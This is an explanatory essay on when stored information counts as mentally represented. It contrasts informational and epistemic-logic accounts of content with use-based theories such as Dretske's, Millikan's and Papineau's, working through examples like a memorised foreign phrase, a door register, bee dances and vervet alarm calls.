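# When stored information counts as represented: use-based criteria for content and mere retrieval

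## What is the difference between storing, retrieving and using information?

A mental representation is an internal state of a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something, usually something outside it. Cognitive scientists use such states to explain a good deal of behaviour. For example, a rat finds its way back to food because something in its brain stands for the layout of the maze. But many things hold information without, on most people's view, representing it to themselves. A tree's rings hold information about its age, but the tree does not use that information. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about what distinguishes representing information from merely holding it. One influential proposal is that a system represents the information it stores only if it also uses that information.

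*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by researchers from all three fields, describes a case that challenges this proposal. A person memorises a phrase in a foreign language by its sound, without knowing what it means. To fill in the case, suppose the phrase means "the last ferry leaves at six". At first she has merely stored it, and if a dockhand shouts the same words at her, she stays where she is. Later a friend asks what she picked up on her travels, and she repeats the phrase perfectly. A listener who speaks the language learns from her when the last ferry leaves, but she still doesn't know. Two years later, after learning the language, she remembers the phrase while standing on the quay at ten to six and runs to catch the ferry.

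Did the trace in her memory always mean that the last ferry leaves at six, or did it come to mean that when she learned the language? The answer depends on several notions that everyday talk about "having information" does not distinguish.

A *vehicle* is the physical state or structure to which people ascribe content, here the lasting change in her brain. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, notes that the word is useful for discussing such a thing without deciding what it represents, or whether it represents anything. *Content* is what the vehicle represents, and so what would have to be true for the vehicle to be accurate. If the trace has the ferry content, a change of timetable makes it inaccurate. *Misrepresentation* is content that does not fit the facts, and Martínez notes that it is widely agreed that any theory of representation must allow for it.

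A state *carries information* about a condition when the two are statistically dependent, as smoke carries information about fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) distinguishes carrying information from anyone's ability to exploit it, which requires awareness that the two go together.

*Retrieval* is producing stored information again, in the same or an equivalent form, in response to a cue or query. Engineers treat it as a kind of communication. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* explains that a disk drive sends a message from one time to another, much as a telephone line sends one between places. On this view, retrieval succeeds when the output matches the input, and engineers can improve the match without knowing what the bits are about. In MacKay's example, a drive that flips one bit in ten reduces its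 error rate to about three in a hundred by storing every bit three times and taking the majority value.

A system *uses* a stored state when that state guides further processing or action in a way that depends on what the state carries information about. Theories spell this out differently, but even this rough definition shows that retrieval and use can overlap. When the traveller repeats her phrase, the trace guides her speech in a way that depends on the sounds she once heard, so she already uses it as a record of those sounds. She cannot yet use it as a record of when the ferry leaves. A claim of "mere retrieval" must therefore specify what the information is about, because a system can merely retrieve information about one thing while using information about another.

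### How much a memory cell carries

Mutual information is a standard measure of statistical dependence. For example, suppose a memory cell with two states, "open" and "shut", records the position of a door. The door is open half the time, and the cell matches its position 90% of the time, whether the door is open or shut.

Uncertainty about a variable, its entropy *H*, is the average of −log₂ *p* over the values the variable can take, where *p* is the probability of each value. For a door that is open half the time, the entropy is exactly 1 bit. Someone who knows the state of the cell is less uncertain, since one position now has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1:

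H(door | cell) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bit

Mutual information is the drop from one figure to the other:

I(door; cell) = H(door) − H(door | cell) ≈ 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bit

The amount of information a cell carries depends on how often the door is open, as well as on how often the cell matches it. If the door is open only a tenth of the time, a cell with the same error rate carries about 0.21 bit. A cell stuck on "shut" would carry no information, even though it would also match this door 90% of the time.

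The calculation still gives 0.531 bit whether the original cell is wired to a burglar alarm or sealed in a box that nobody will ever open, so long as the alarm disturbs neither the door nor the cell. It needs only the frequencies with which the positions of the door and the states of the cell occur together. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) likewise says that the dependence between ice and past climate holds whether or not anyone examines it.

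Mutual information is also symmetric. The door carries exactly as much information about the cell as the cell does about the door, but nobody supposes that the door represents the cell. Nor does mutual information measure accuracy. A cell with its wires crossed, which shows "open" for a shut door and "shut" for an open one 90% of the time, also carries 0.531 bit, even though an alarm that relied on its readings would be wrong nine times in ten.

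*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) concludes that a system can have high mutual information with a variable in its environment without having any state that represents that variable. This follows if representing a variable means playing a content-sensitive role in the system, which is how the paper uses the term. Anyone who rejects that definition needs another way to explain why representation has a direction and can be in error, because mutual information explains neither.

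### Four aspects that can come apart

Baker and colleagues distinguish four things people may mean when they call an internal state a representation. The state may carry information. The information may be *useful*, meaning relevant to the system's goals. It may be in a *usable format*, meaning one from which a given user can extract it with its limited capacities. And the system may *actually use* the state, in which case the state affects later processing or behaviour.

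Their example of a rat in a maze shows how information can be usable without being useful. The texture of the walls makes no difference to the route, so detailed information about texture is no use to a rat looking for the way through, however easily the rest of its brain could read it. If the rat starts looking for a place to climb out, the same information becomes useful, even if the vehicle does not change. Usefulness depends on the task and on how an investigator describes it. Texture is irrelevant if the task is described as "get through the maze", but it may be relevant if the task is described as "find food".

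Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but that information is tangled up with lighting, position and angle. Several further stages of processing are needed before a simple readout could recover it. Yet according to a theorem called the data processing inequality, mutual information with the source can never increase along a causal chain. So if only the amount of information mattered, no later stage of vision could represent an object better than the signals from the eye do. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, report that sophisticated statistical models can already recover an object's category from early visual areas. Later areas add a response that tracks the category and largely ignores features such as the object's orientation.

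An encrypted file makes the same point without any biology, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encryption to motivate a measure of usable information. They begin with a set *V* of prediction rules, the ones that a particular user is able to apply. *H*<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the lowest average error (measured in log-probability) that any rule in the set achieves when it predicts Y with no help, and *H*<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) is the lowest that any rule achieves with X to go on. Usable information is the difference:

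I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X)

If the set contains every possible rule, this reduces to ordinary mutual information. If it contains only what a realistic reader can compute, the two can differ. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a common encryption scheme, where the public key is known. Unlimited computation could convert either the plain text or the cipher text into the other, so both have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. But a reader of ordinary language gets a great deal of usable information from the plain text and almost none from the cipher text. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although it cannot create mutual information.

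The example depends on the kind of encryption. *Cryptographic Nature* (2015) describes the one-time pad, which combines each bit of the message with a bit from a random key of the same length. The message and the ciphertext are then statistically independent, so the encrypted file on its own carries no information about the message. Only files encrypted with weaker schemes contain that information in an unusable format.

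Format is always relative to a user. Baker and colleagues observe that an encrypted file could count as representing its original contents for whoever holds the key. Similarly, a person's retina could count as representing objects for that person, whose brain contains the elaborate decoder needed, but for nobody else. The traveller's case is similar, except that learning a language makes information usable mainly by changing the reader, whereas decryption rewrites the vehicle. The traveller's old trace may survive more or less as it was.

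Information can go unused even when all the other conditions are met. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people look at apples and decide whether to eat them. One brain area responds to ripeness and drives the decision. Its activity spills over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. An investigator could read the apple's ripeness from the neighbouring area, and could even predict from it whether the person will eat, because that area's activity and the decision both depend on the first area. "Use implies causality," they write, and a correlation cannot establish causality, so decoding information from a brain does not show that the brain uses it.

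### Three levels of representation

Researchers build different notions of representation out of these aspects, and Baker and colleagues sort the notions into three levels.

At Level 1, "representations as information", any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Machine-learning researchers often talk this way about the hidden layers of a neural network, which lets them compare layers mathematically without first settling what representation is. But Level 1 has no principle for identifying misrepresentation. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the left for a cup on the right, and we would naturally say that their visual system has the location wrong. Yet their internal states carry as much information about the cup as anyone else's. Level 1 also does little to narrow down what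 a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a patch of texture, and so plausibly represents all three.

Level 2, representations as usable, adds that the information must be relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. This means a representation can be wrong. If a brain area's job is to help find other people, its response to an electrical socket that looks like a face is a mistake, whereas at Level 1 the area would represent "face or face-like socket" and always be right. But someone has to specify the system's goals and what it can decode, and Level 2 provides no way to settle disagreements about either. A state may also meet every Level 2 criterion without affecting anything.

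At Level 3, representations as used, only states with the right causal role qualify. Investigators at this level look for the states that actually led to a piece of behaviour, including those that led to a mistake. The traveller is a hard case for this level. Before she learns the language, her trace does nothing that depends on what the phrase means, so Level 3 excludes it, although the trace will matter later and may even help her learn. Baker and colleagues think that Level 2 handles such cases better.

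They insist that the later levels are "not necessarily more correct" than the earlier ones. They think each level suits its own research, and once that is clear, the question of which one is *really* representation matters much less. An informal poll they ran at a neuroscience conference in 2024 found people at all three levels. Some reported publishing at a lower level than they think at, but no one reported publishing at a higher one. That may only mean that causal claims are harder to publish.

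This seems right as advice about scientific vocabulary, but it is a less satisfying answer to the question about the traveller. If content is what would have to be the case for a state to be accurate, then a notion of representation that leaves no room for inaccuracy does not capture content, however useful it is in the study of neural networks. Baker and colleagues partly concede this when they allow that philosophers who want representation to distinguish minds from other things may need more than any of the three levels provides.

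Information alone seems too little for representation, and the dispute is over what to add. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds nearly every candidate: the state must carry information that the system can exploit, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour towards the thing represented, and the state must play a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. By this standard, the traveller's trace was not about the ferry until she could act on it. Theories that derive content from use tend to agree, while their opponents reply that she could hardly have used the trace unless it already had its content. A middle position is possible because, as Martínez points out, what makes a state a representation is a separate question from what it represents. Use might therefore be needed to make a state a representation without determining its content. Which of the four aspects does content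 require: information that is useful, information in a format the system could use, information that the system does use, or something that has nothing to do with use?

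## Can content be fixed without asking how the information is used?

On an *extensional* account, content can be fixed without asking how the information is used. What a state represents depends only on which conditions in the world it correlates with, or on which outputs it yields when queried. On an *intentional* account, a state has content only if it stands for something for the system, so that the system can get things wrong. These labels are not standard, and other philosophers may use them differently.

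The spelling of the labels can also cause confusion. *Intentional*, with a t, means being about something, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines the noun as "aboutness". *Intensional*, with an s, means sensitive to how a thing is described. In the stock example, every creature with a heart has kidneys and vice versa, so the two descriptions pick out the same animals. Anyone who has weighed every creature with a heart has therefore also weighed every creature with kidneys. But a child may believe that her hamster has a heart and have no opinion about kidneys, so swapping one description for the other can turn a true report of her belief into a false one.

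Beliefs are intentional and reports of them are intensional, which is why people confuse the two. But a sentence can be intensional without being about anybody's mind. For example, it is logically true that every creature with a heart has a heart, but not that every creature with a heart has kidneys, even if exactly the same creatures have both.

### What a register knows

The most exact extensional account comes from computer science. In a distributed system, processors exchange messages, and each processor can act only on the information that reaches it. Designers naturally talk about what the processors know. Halpern and Moses (1990) give a typical example in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*: once the sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that its packet has arrived, so it can safely discard its copy and send the next packet.

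Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, define this sense of "knows". A global state of the system consists of the state of the environment together with the local state of every component. A component *i* knows a fact *p* in global state *s* if *p* is true in every possible global state in which *i* has the same local state as it has in *s*:

K<sub>i</sub> p holds at s if and only if p holds at every possible s′ with s′<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub>

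For example, a one-bit register might be connected to a door sensor. The register holds a 1 only when the door is open, but the sensor is slow and sometimes leaves it at 0 for a moment after the door opens. The possible combinations are an open door with a 1, an open door with a 0, and a shut door with a 0. The door is open in every possible state where the register holds a 1, so a register holding a 1 counts as knowing that the door is open. When it holds a 0, the door could be open or shut, so it doesn't count as knowing which.

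Now suppose that a wire runs from the register to a burglar alarm, and someone cuts it. If the alarm never affected the door or the register, the same three combinations remain possible. Under the definition, a register that holds a 1 therefore still knows that the door is open, although nothing will respond to it. Before the cut, the alarm rang only when the register held a 1, so a ringing alarm also knew that the door was open. Now the alarm is always silent and knows nothing about the door's position. Defenders of the definition can fairly say that this is the right result, since the register has kept its information and the alarm has lost access to it.

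The definition does not imply that the register understands anything. Fagin and colleagues call the notion external, a tool for the designer, and point out that a process cannot answer questions based on it. Halpern and Moses add that a processor can have such knowledge without being aware of it or computing anything. They also note that a component that never changes state still knows every fact that is true in all possible states of the system. A brick in the door frame, if counted as a component, would know that the register never holds a 1 while the door is shut, even though the brick has no mutual information with anything.

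The robotics researchers Rosenschein and Kaelbling built on the same idea. Their 1986 paper, *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, defined a machine's knowledge by the correlation between its state and the state of its environment. The prevailing view in the 1980s was that a machine knows a fact only if its state encodes the fact as a sentence or encodes other sentences from which it follows. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, found this view too limited. An online overview of Rosenschein and Kaelbling's work, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994), describes a program called RULER. The programmer specifies that bit 1 is on only when it is raining, that rain makes the ground wet, and that a certain output bit should be on only if the ground is wet. RULER then designs a circuit whose output fits that specification. The circuit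 contains no sentences about rain. On this approach, the output bit means that the ground is wet because it correlates with the ground being wet.

### Adding the ability to answer

The definition credits components with far more knowledge than they can act on. Whatever follows logically from what a component knows also counts as known, so even the register knows every truth of logic. Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, observe that an agent that has to act on its knowledge must be able to compute it, and they add a condition to match. They divide an agent's local state into its data, ℓ, and an algorithm, A, which takes a question and the data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of p just when

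A(p, ℓ) = "Yes"

A "No" means that the agent does not know that p is true, which is different from knowing that p is false. A "?" means that the agent cannot work out whether it knows.

The algorithm is put inside the agent's state because an agent that cannot tell which algorithm to follow does not have the answer. For any yes-or-no question, either "always say yes" or "always say no" gives the right answer, and anyone can follow either rule without knowing which one is right.

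In a second public-key encryption example, two people receive the same encrypted message, but only one has the secret key. By the original definition, both know the message's content because the encrypted text determines it, but only the person with the key has algorithmic knowledge.

This is a condition on retrieval, however, not on use. Suppose the register has an algorithm that answers "Yes" to "Is the door open?" when the bit is 1, and "?" otherwise. If we cut the wire to the alarm and never ask the question, the register still has algorithmic knowledge, because the definition concerns only what the algorithm would return. A lookup table of ready-made answers could also meet the definition.

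An example from Halpern and colleagues shows how easily information can go unused. A sender keeps transmitting a message until the recipient acknowledges it. The sender then hears from a third machine, which could have sent its message only if the original had already arrived. The sender now has enough information to stop, but it usually keeps transmitting because its program responds only to the acknowledgement. An algorithm that could draw the inference would give the sender algorithmic knowledge, but the sender would behave as before unless someone also rewrote its program to act on the answer.

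The algorithmic account of knowledge handles the traveller's case quite well. If someone had asked her in her own language whether the last ferry leaves at six, she could at first only have answered "?". Once she had learned the foreign language, she could have answered "Yes", however far she was from the quay. So the important change came when she learned the language, and running for the boat made no difference. But if her friend had asked the question in the foreign words, she might have recognised the sounds and said "Yes" even before she learned the language.

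Halpern and colleagues allow an algorithm's output to depend on how a question is worded. An algorithm could answer "Yes" about hearts and "?" about kidneys, so algorithmic knowledge is intensional. Under their definition, an algorithm can also answer "Yes" when p is false, unless it is *sound*, meaning that its definite answers about what the agent knows are always correct.

So algorithmic knowledge allows for both error and sensitivity to description without mentioning use. But its content comes from whoever builds the formal model and specifies which sentences are true in which states. The algorithm's "Yes" is about the door because the modeller has interpreted the question as being about the door. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the similar point that a sound is a word only if speakers have given it a meaning. Algorithmic knowledge can therefore be used to work out which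 meaningful questions a system can answer, but not to explain why anything in the system has meaning.

### Dretske on information

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain meaning without presupposing it. He began with a strict definition of information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal carries the information that something is the case only if the probability that it is the case, given the signal, is 1 (summarised in Ryder 2009, *Problems of representation II*).

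Dretske's condition is much more demanding than mutual information. When the memory cell that is right 90% of the time shows "open", it does not carry the information, in his sense, that the door is open. A 1 in the register does, because it leaves no chance that the door is shut. Dretske requires certainty because a chain of certain links is itself certain, however long it is, whereas two links that are each right 90% of the time can make a chain that is right only about 80% of the time.

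Dretske also distinguished three orders of intentionality, based on how finely a state can separate conditions that go together. Suppose a scanner lights up only when the animal inside it has a heart. If animals with hearts merely happen to have kidneys, the light guarantees a heart but not kidneys. It can therefore carry the information that the animal has a heart without carrying the information that it has kidneys, which is the first order of intentionality.

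If a law of nature links having a heart to having kidneys, the light guarantees both and so carries information about both. A belief can be about one without the other, as the child's belief about her hamster is, and this gives it the second order. The third order is the same ability applied to conditions linked by logic or meaning alone. For example, someone can believe that two switches are not both on without believing that at least one is off. Beliefs have all three orders, but information on its own has only the first.

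Knowledge in distributed systems has the same limit. The scanner can know that an animal has a heart without knowing that it has kidneys only if the modeller counts an animal with a heart and no kidneys as possible. So extensional accounts cover possible cases as well as actual ones, but they cannot distinguish conditions that occur together in every possible case.

Dretske therefore restricted a belief's content to the most specific information it carries, as Ryder explains, so that recognising a tuba need not mean recognising a brass instrument. This helps less with hearts and kidneys. If it is a law that every creature with a heart has kidneys and every creature with kidneys has a heart, neither condition is more specific than the other. Dretske could still appeal to causes. For instance, the scanner might respond to a heartbeat and to nothing that kidneys do.

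### Why error is harder

Suppose that damp can short the sensor, so that the register holds a 1 while the door is shut. Under the definition, the register is still never wrong. If the designer treats damp as possible, a 1 no longer guarantees an open door, and the register counts as knowing only that the door is open or the sensor is damp, which is true. If the designer ignores damp, a 1 guarantees an open door within the model, but the model excludes the damp sensor, so the definition doesn't apply to it.

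Ryder uses a thermometer to illustrate the same difficulty for Dretske. If alcohol could leak out through a hole in the glass, a given height of the column guarantees only that the temperature is 10°C and the glass is intact, or that it is 10.5°C and there is a hole of a certain size, or one of very many other combinations. If the column represents this whole list of alternatives, it is never mistaken. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*.

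Dretske's early response was to define information relative to *channel conditions*, such as intact glass. But the right conditions seem to depend on the content, since recognising tubas requires good light and recognising stars requires darkness. We would therefore have to know what a state represents to choose the conditions that were supposed to fix its content.

Accepting probabilities below 1 also creates problems. The judgement that there is a tuba correlates most strongly with something like "a tuba at close range in good light", which is too narrow to be its content. But if we accept weaker correlations, we soon include cases that should count as mistakes, such as a small person holding a euphonium.

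We could narrow down what a thermometer represents by appealing to its user, and say that it represents 10°C because we read it that way. Ryder warns of an infinite regress if our own mental states need readers too. But the regress arises only if the user must already have states with content, and a mechanism can respond to a signal without having any. Dretske later made content depend on how learning gives a state control over behaviour. Still, the problems with correlation don't prove that content requires use, since Robert Cummins has defended use-independent content without relying on correlation.

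### What the extensional account does well

An account that ignores what a particular user can do is useful for finding the limits on what any user could do. Halpern and Moses apply theirs to a well-known puzzle. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but whichever attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but will not move without confirmation. General B confirms, but he cannot be sure the confirmation arrived, so he needs General A to confirm receiving it.

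Halpern and Moses prove that if neither general would attack when no message gets through, any plan that guarantees they never attack separately also guarantees they never attack at all. To attack, they would need *common knowledge* of the attack, meaning that each knows of it, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge. The proof holds however clever the generals are, because it depends only on which courses of events they cannot tell apart. It would be hard to prove such a broad result from a theory that started with how the generals use messages.

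The extensional account is also measurable and, up to a point, objective. Once someone has listed the possible states of a system, anyone can check what each component knows and, if the states have probabilities, use mutual information to measure how much. But people can disagree about the list. Halpern and Moses think there is no uniquely correct answer to what it means for a processor to know something. For example, a processor can forget what it once knew if only its current state counts, but not if its whole history does. Fagin and colleagues likewise show that whether some combinations of knowledge are possible depends on assumptions about the system, such as whether a storm can interrupt its messages. An engineer can make these choices to suit the job, but a theory of what an animal's states represent needs some other basis for them.

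### Hutto and Myin's demand

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that even adding a biological function to a correlation does not produce content. They call the difficulty of explaining content in natural terms the Hard Problem of Content. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) find two requirements for content in Hutto and Myin's books. A state with content must be truth-evaluable, meaning it can be true or false. It must also be intensional, meaning it represents its object under one description and not another.

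Hutto and Myin criticize *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that derive content from functions. They accept that natural selection has given animals states that track their surroundings and guide their responses, but they deny that these states represent the surroundings as being a certain way. They think real content depends on social practices, and that more basic minds work without it.

Mann and Pain's example of automatic headlights illustrates the disagreement. A sensor tracks the light level and turns on the lamps when it gets dark. If mud covers the sensor at noon, the lamps come on unnecessarily, and an engineer can trace the failure to the sensor's signal. Hutto and Myin can accept all of this, but they ask whether the signal is false or has merely failed to do its job.

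Mann and Pain agree that a function of correlating with something is not enough to turn correlation into content. But they argue that Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics does not rely on that function alone. In her theory, the producer and consumer of a signal are designed, by evolution or otherwise, to work together, and the consumer's function determines which state of affairs the signal is *supposed* to correspond to. The headlight signal is supposed to correspond to darkness, because the lamps help only in the dark. The signal is therefore false at noon, while one that misfires at midnight is true by accident, because it is dark.

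This seems to me the best available answer to the problem of the damp sensor. Once the register has an alarm whose function is to ring when the door is open, a 1 can misrepresent the door. But this answer depends on a consumer, which the extensional accounts left out. It lets teleosemantics meet Hutto and Myin's first demand, but it doesn't support the idea that correlation alone can fix content.

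Some critics think that truth requires more than this, but Mann and Pain complain that they rarely explain what. John Haugeland, who comes closer than most to explaining it, imagines a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. A certain pattern of red and green stripes also sets off the birds' yellow-detector, so they avoid some edible butterflies too. Since every healthy bird does this, Haugeland sees no biological sense in which the species mistakes the stripes for yellow. He thinks truth also requires a commitment to objects that behave consistently, but Mann and Pain reply that this commitment might itself rest on functions. The birds could also be mistaken about something other than colour on a consumer-based theory. If the purpose of avoiding butterflies is to avoid poison, the birds are wrong about whether the striped ones are poisonous,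 whatever their detector represents about colour.

Piccinini, in the blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, suspects that this is only an argument about the word "content", and suggests that cognitive scientists could call the disputed states "schmepresentations" and carry on. He adds that if nothing natural can explain content, Hutto and Myin cannot explain the content that they accept in language. Hutto replied in the comments that he and Myin had set a low bar for content, requiring only conditions of satisfaction, which need not be propositional. Mann and Pain also worry that the dispute might be verbal, since both sides agree about how the signals work and when they fail, but they think the demand for intensionality makes the disagreement real.

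Mann and Pain give the example of Fred, who reads that Mark Twain has died and is mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a much-loved neighbour, has died, and Fred is upset. He does not know that Twain and Clemens were the same man. If content consists only of truth conditions, the grocer told him nothing new, which leaves his grief unexplained. The traditional answer is that the two beliefs present the man in different ways, and that this is part of their content. Mann and Pain instead follow Millikan and locate the difference in the vehicles, the mental structures that carry the content. Fred has two separate structures that stand for one man, and only one of them is connected to his beliefs about his neighbour. That is enough to explain his grief, so they conclude that a theory of content need not make content intensional.

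This works well for two names of one man, but not for hearts and kidneys, which are different organs. The belief that a hamster has a heart and the belief that it has kidneys would be false in different circumstances, so the difference between them cannot lie only in their vehicles. Hutto and Myin object that explanations by natural selection cannot capture such differences, because if a mechanism helped its owners by responding to creatures with hearts, it also helped them by responding to creatures with kidneys. Defenders of teleosemantics therefore have to show why only one of the two conditions explains the consumer's success.

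## How could use give a stored state its content?

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and other bees follow the dance and fly out to the flowers. The dance carries information about where the nectar is, but also about the dancer's health and the route she took home. Use-based theories of content are meant to single out one of these as the dance's content, based on what the other bees do in response and what must be true for that response to succeed.

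Ruth Millikan starts with the user, or consumer, of information because a system can't use information unless something in the system takes it in. In a passage that *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology* quotes, she imagines a system full of natural signs, all of which carry information in Dretske's sense. They could not serve the system as information "unless the signs were understood by the system" as signs of one thing rather than another. So something about the consumer must amount to its taking a sign to be a sign of a particular thing. She argues that once we know what that is, we can work out what each sign means to the consumer, and anything else the sign carries information about is irrelevant.

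Millikan explains "understood" in terms of biological function. This avoids assuming that the consumer already has thoughts, which would bring back the regress that Ryder described.

### What a bee dance has to match

A device's *proper function* is an effect that explains why devices of its kind still exist. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* explains that hearts that pumped blood helped their owners reproduce, which led to more hearts. Hearts also thump, but thumping didn't help their owners reproduce, so it is only a side effect. The selection need not be genetic. When a trained rat presses a lever for food, pressing is the proper function of the capacity it has learned, because earlier presses earned the rewards that maintained the capacity. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, so it counts as malfunctioning.

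Millikan's theory requires a producer and a consumer that cooperate, and these can be separate animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives her example of beavers that dive for cover when a nearby beaver slaps the water with its tail. In the hive, the dancing bee is the producer and the bees that follow her are the consumers. Within a single animal, the producer might be a sensory system and the consumer a motor system.

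To find the content of a dance, we first ask what the followers' response is for. Bees still follow dances because doing so brought their ancestors nectar. Next we ask how it did that. A follower flies off at the same angle to the sun as the dancer's "waggle run" made with the vertical, and the longer the run, the farther she flies. On the flights that explain why the habit survived, she found nectar at the end because the nectar was there. All those flights therefore depended on the same match between dance and nectar, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* state as a rule:

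waggle run at x° clockwise from the vertical, y cm long → nectar at x° clockwise from the sun, k × y cm away

Biologists have to find the constant k by experiment. If k were 5,000, a run of 2 cm at 30° would have the content that there is nectar 100 metres away, 30° clockwise from the sun.

Millikan calls this match a *Normal condition* of the followers' success. A Normal condition helps to explain how consumers performed their function on the past occasions that kept their kind going. She capitalizes the word to distinguish this sense from "usual". If rain has washed out the flowers since the dancer left them, her dance is false, however well the others follow it. A follower might still find different nectar on the way, but this would not make the dance true, because her ancestors did not survive through such accidents.

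A use-based account requires much less reliability than Dretske's early definition of information did. Honeybee dances need only have matched the location of nectar often enough for the bees that followed them to benefit. Successful flights also needed oxygen and gravity, and critics have asked why the dance is not about those as well. One reply is that content includes only conditions that vary with the dance, and oxygen is present whichever way the dancer points.

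A bee's dance may also be the first at its exact angle and length, so no ancestor can have benefited from the same dance. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains Millikan's answer with the example of a chameleon. Its camouflage mechanism has the function of matching its skin to whatever is behind it, so a shade of brown that no chameleon has had before can have the *derived* function of matching a particular branch. In the same way, a new dance gets its content from the history of the whole system of dances. On Millikan's theory, then, the use that determines content is mostly past use, and a dance can be true or false even if no bee follows it.

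### Behaviour that suits the circumstances

David Papineau states the idea more generally. Suppose a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve some end E. Then R represents the condition C that would ensure that B leads to E.

Papineau's main example is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya. Field research from 1980 found that vervets respond to leopard alarms by running up trees, to eagle alarms by looking up and to snake alarms by looking down. Papineau thinks these responses determine what the calls mean, because each response helps the monkeys survive only when the corresponding predator is nearby.

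On Papineau's account, the causes of the monkeys' call do not determine its meaning. He supposes for the sake of argument that clouds and aeroplanes trigger most of the vervets' eagle alarms. The call would still mean that there is an eagle, because looking up benefits the monkeys only when an eagle is there. A thing can have a function that it rarely fulfils. Nearly all sperm, for example, die without fertilising an egg. Papineau also avoids the disjunction problem, because he does not start with a list of the call's causes and then have to exclude some of them from its content.

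Useful false beliefs are a harder case for Papineau's theory. Suppose that most healthy people overrate their social standing, and that the biological purpose of this is to keep them enterprising. Their beliefs would then serve their purpose precisely when they are false. Papineau answers that such a belief has two functions, and that its content depends only on the function of guiding action towards whatever the person currently wants. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100, believing that she is popular, will get the money only if she is right. This answer is fair if Papineau can identify the relevant function without mentioning truth, as he seems to do with "guiding action towards what the person wants".

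For creatures that have desires, Papineau explains the content of desires first. A desire represents the effect it has the function of producing, and a belief represents the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desire. If a desire for food and some belief together send a man to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. But the man also relies on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether he can walk that far. Papineau therefore applies the formula to whole sets of beliefs, and compares overlapping sets to find what each belief contributes. Even a full set of true beliefs does not guarantee success, since the man also needs gravity and may have no beliefs about it. The theory also has difficulty with desires that never produce their objects, such as the desire for sunny weather. The content of that desire would have to come from simpler concepts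 that got their content in other ways.

*A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* (Stegmann 2009) gives the consumer an even larger role. Biologists credit many animal signals with content even though the signals lack the cooperation between producer and consumer that Millikan requires. Stegmann concludes that consumers alone make something a representation and determine what it represents, so one trait can mean different things to different consumers. If a cricket's song attracts both females and a fly whose larvae feed on crickets, for example, it could mean a mate to the female and a host to the fly.

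Artiga, in *Signaling without Cooperation*, defends the cooperation requirement against such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the supposed counterexamples are all signals between animals, so they do not bear directly on states inside one animal. But the dispute seems to matter for tree rings. If having a consumer is enough for representation, a ring could represent a dry year to any creature that had evolved or learned to use it. On Millikan's theory it could not, because nothing shaped the tree to make signals for anybody.

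### Recruiting an indicator

Fred Dretske agreed that use matters, but he thought that what a state carries information about matters too. In his later work, he says that a state *indicates* a condition when it carries information, in his strict sense, about that condition. A representation has the *function* of indicating something and may fail to do so, which is why it can be wrong even though an indicator cannot. By 1988, he held that a state gets this function when learning recruits it to cause a movement because of what it indicates.

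Suppose that a rat has a brain state that occurs only when a lamp in its cage is on. At first the state does nothing. A lever in the cage delivers food only while the lamp is on. The rat presses it at odd moments, and the rewards gradually strengthen the connection between the state and pressing, until the state reliably makes the rat press. The state gained this control because it indicated that the lamp was on, and a state that occurred regardless of the lamp would not have gained it. If a fault in the brain later triggers the state while the lamp is off, the state misrepresents the lamp as on. The memory cell in its sealed box also carries information, but nothing happens because of that information.

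Dretske's account also shows a gap in Millikan's argument. She reasoned that if use makes something a representation, use must also determine its content, because otherwise something could be a representation without representing anything. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that her conclusion does not follow. For Dretske, a state is a representation only if it has a use, but what it represents depends on what it indicated when learning recruited it. Every state that qualifies has therefore indicated something, so it has content.

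On this account, the rat's state indicates the lamp during learning only if it never occurs without the lamp in that period, and Jerry Fodor doubted whether animals' states are often so reliable. Dretske himself worried about certain ocean bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which also takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can draw them up into the water that kills them. This looks like misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

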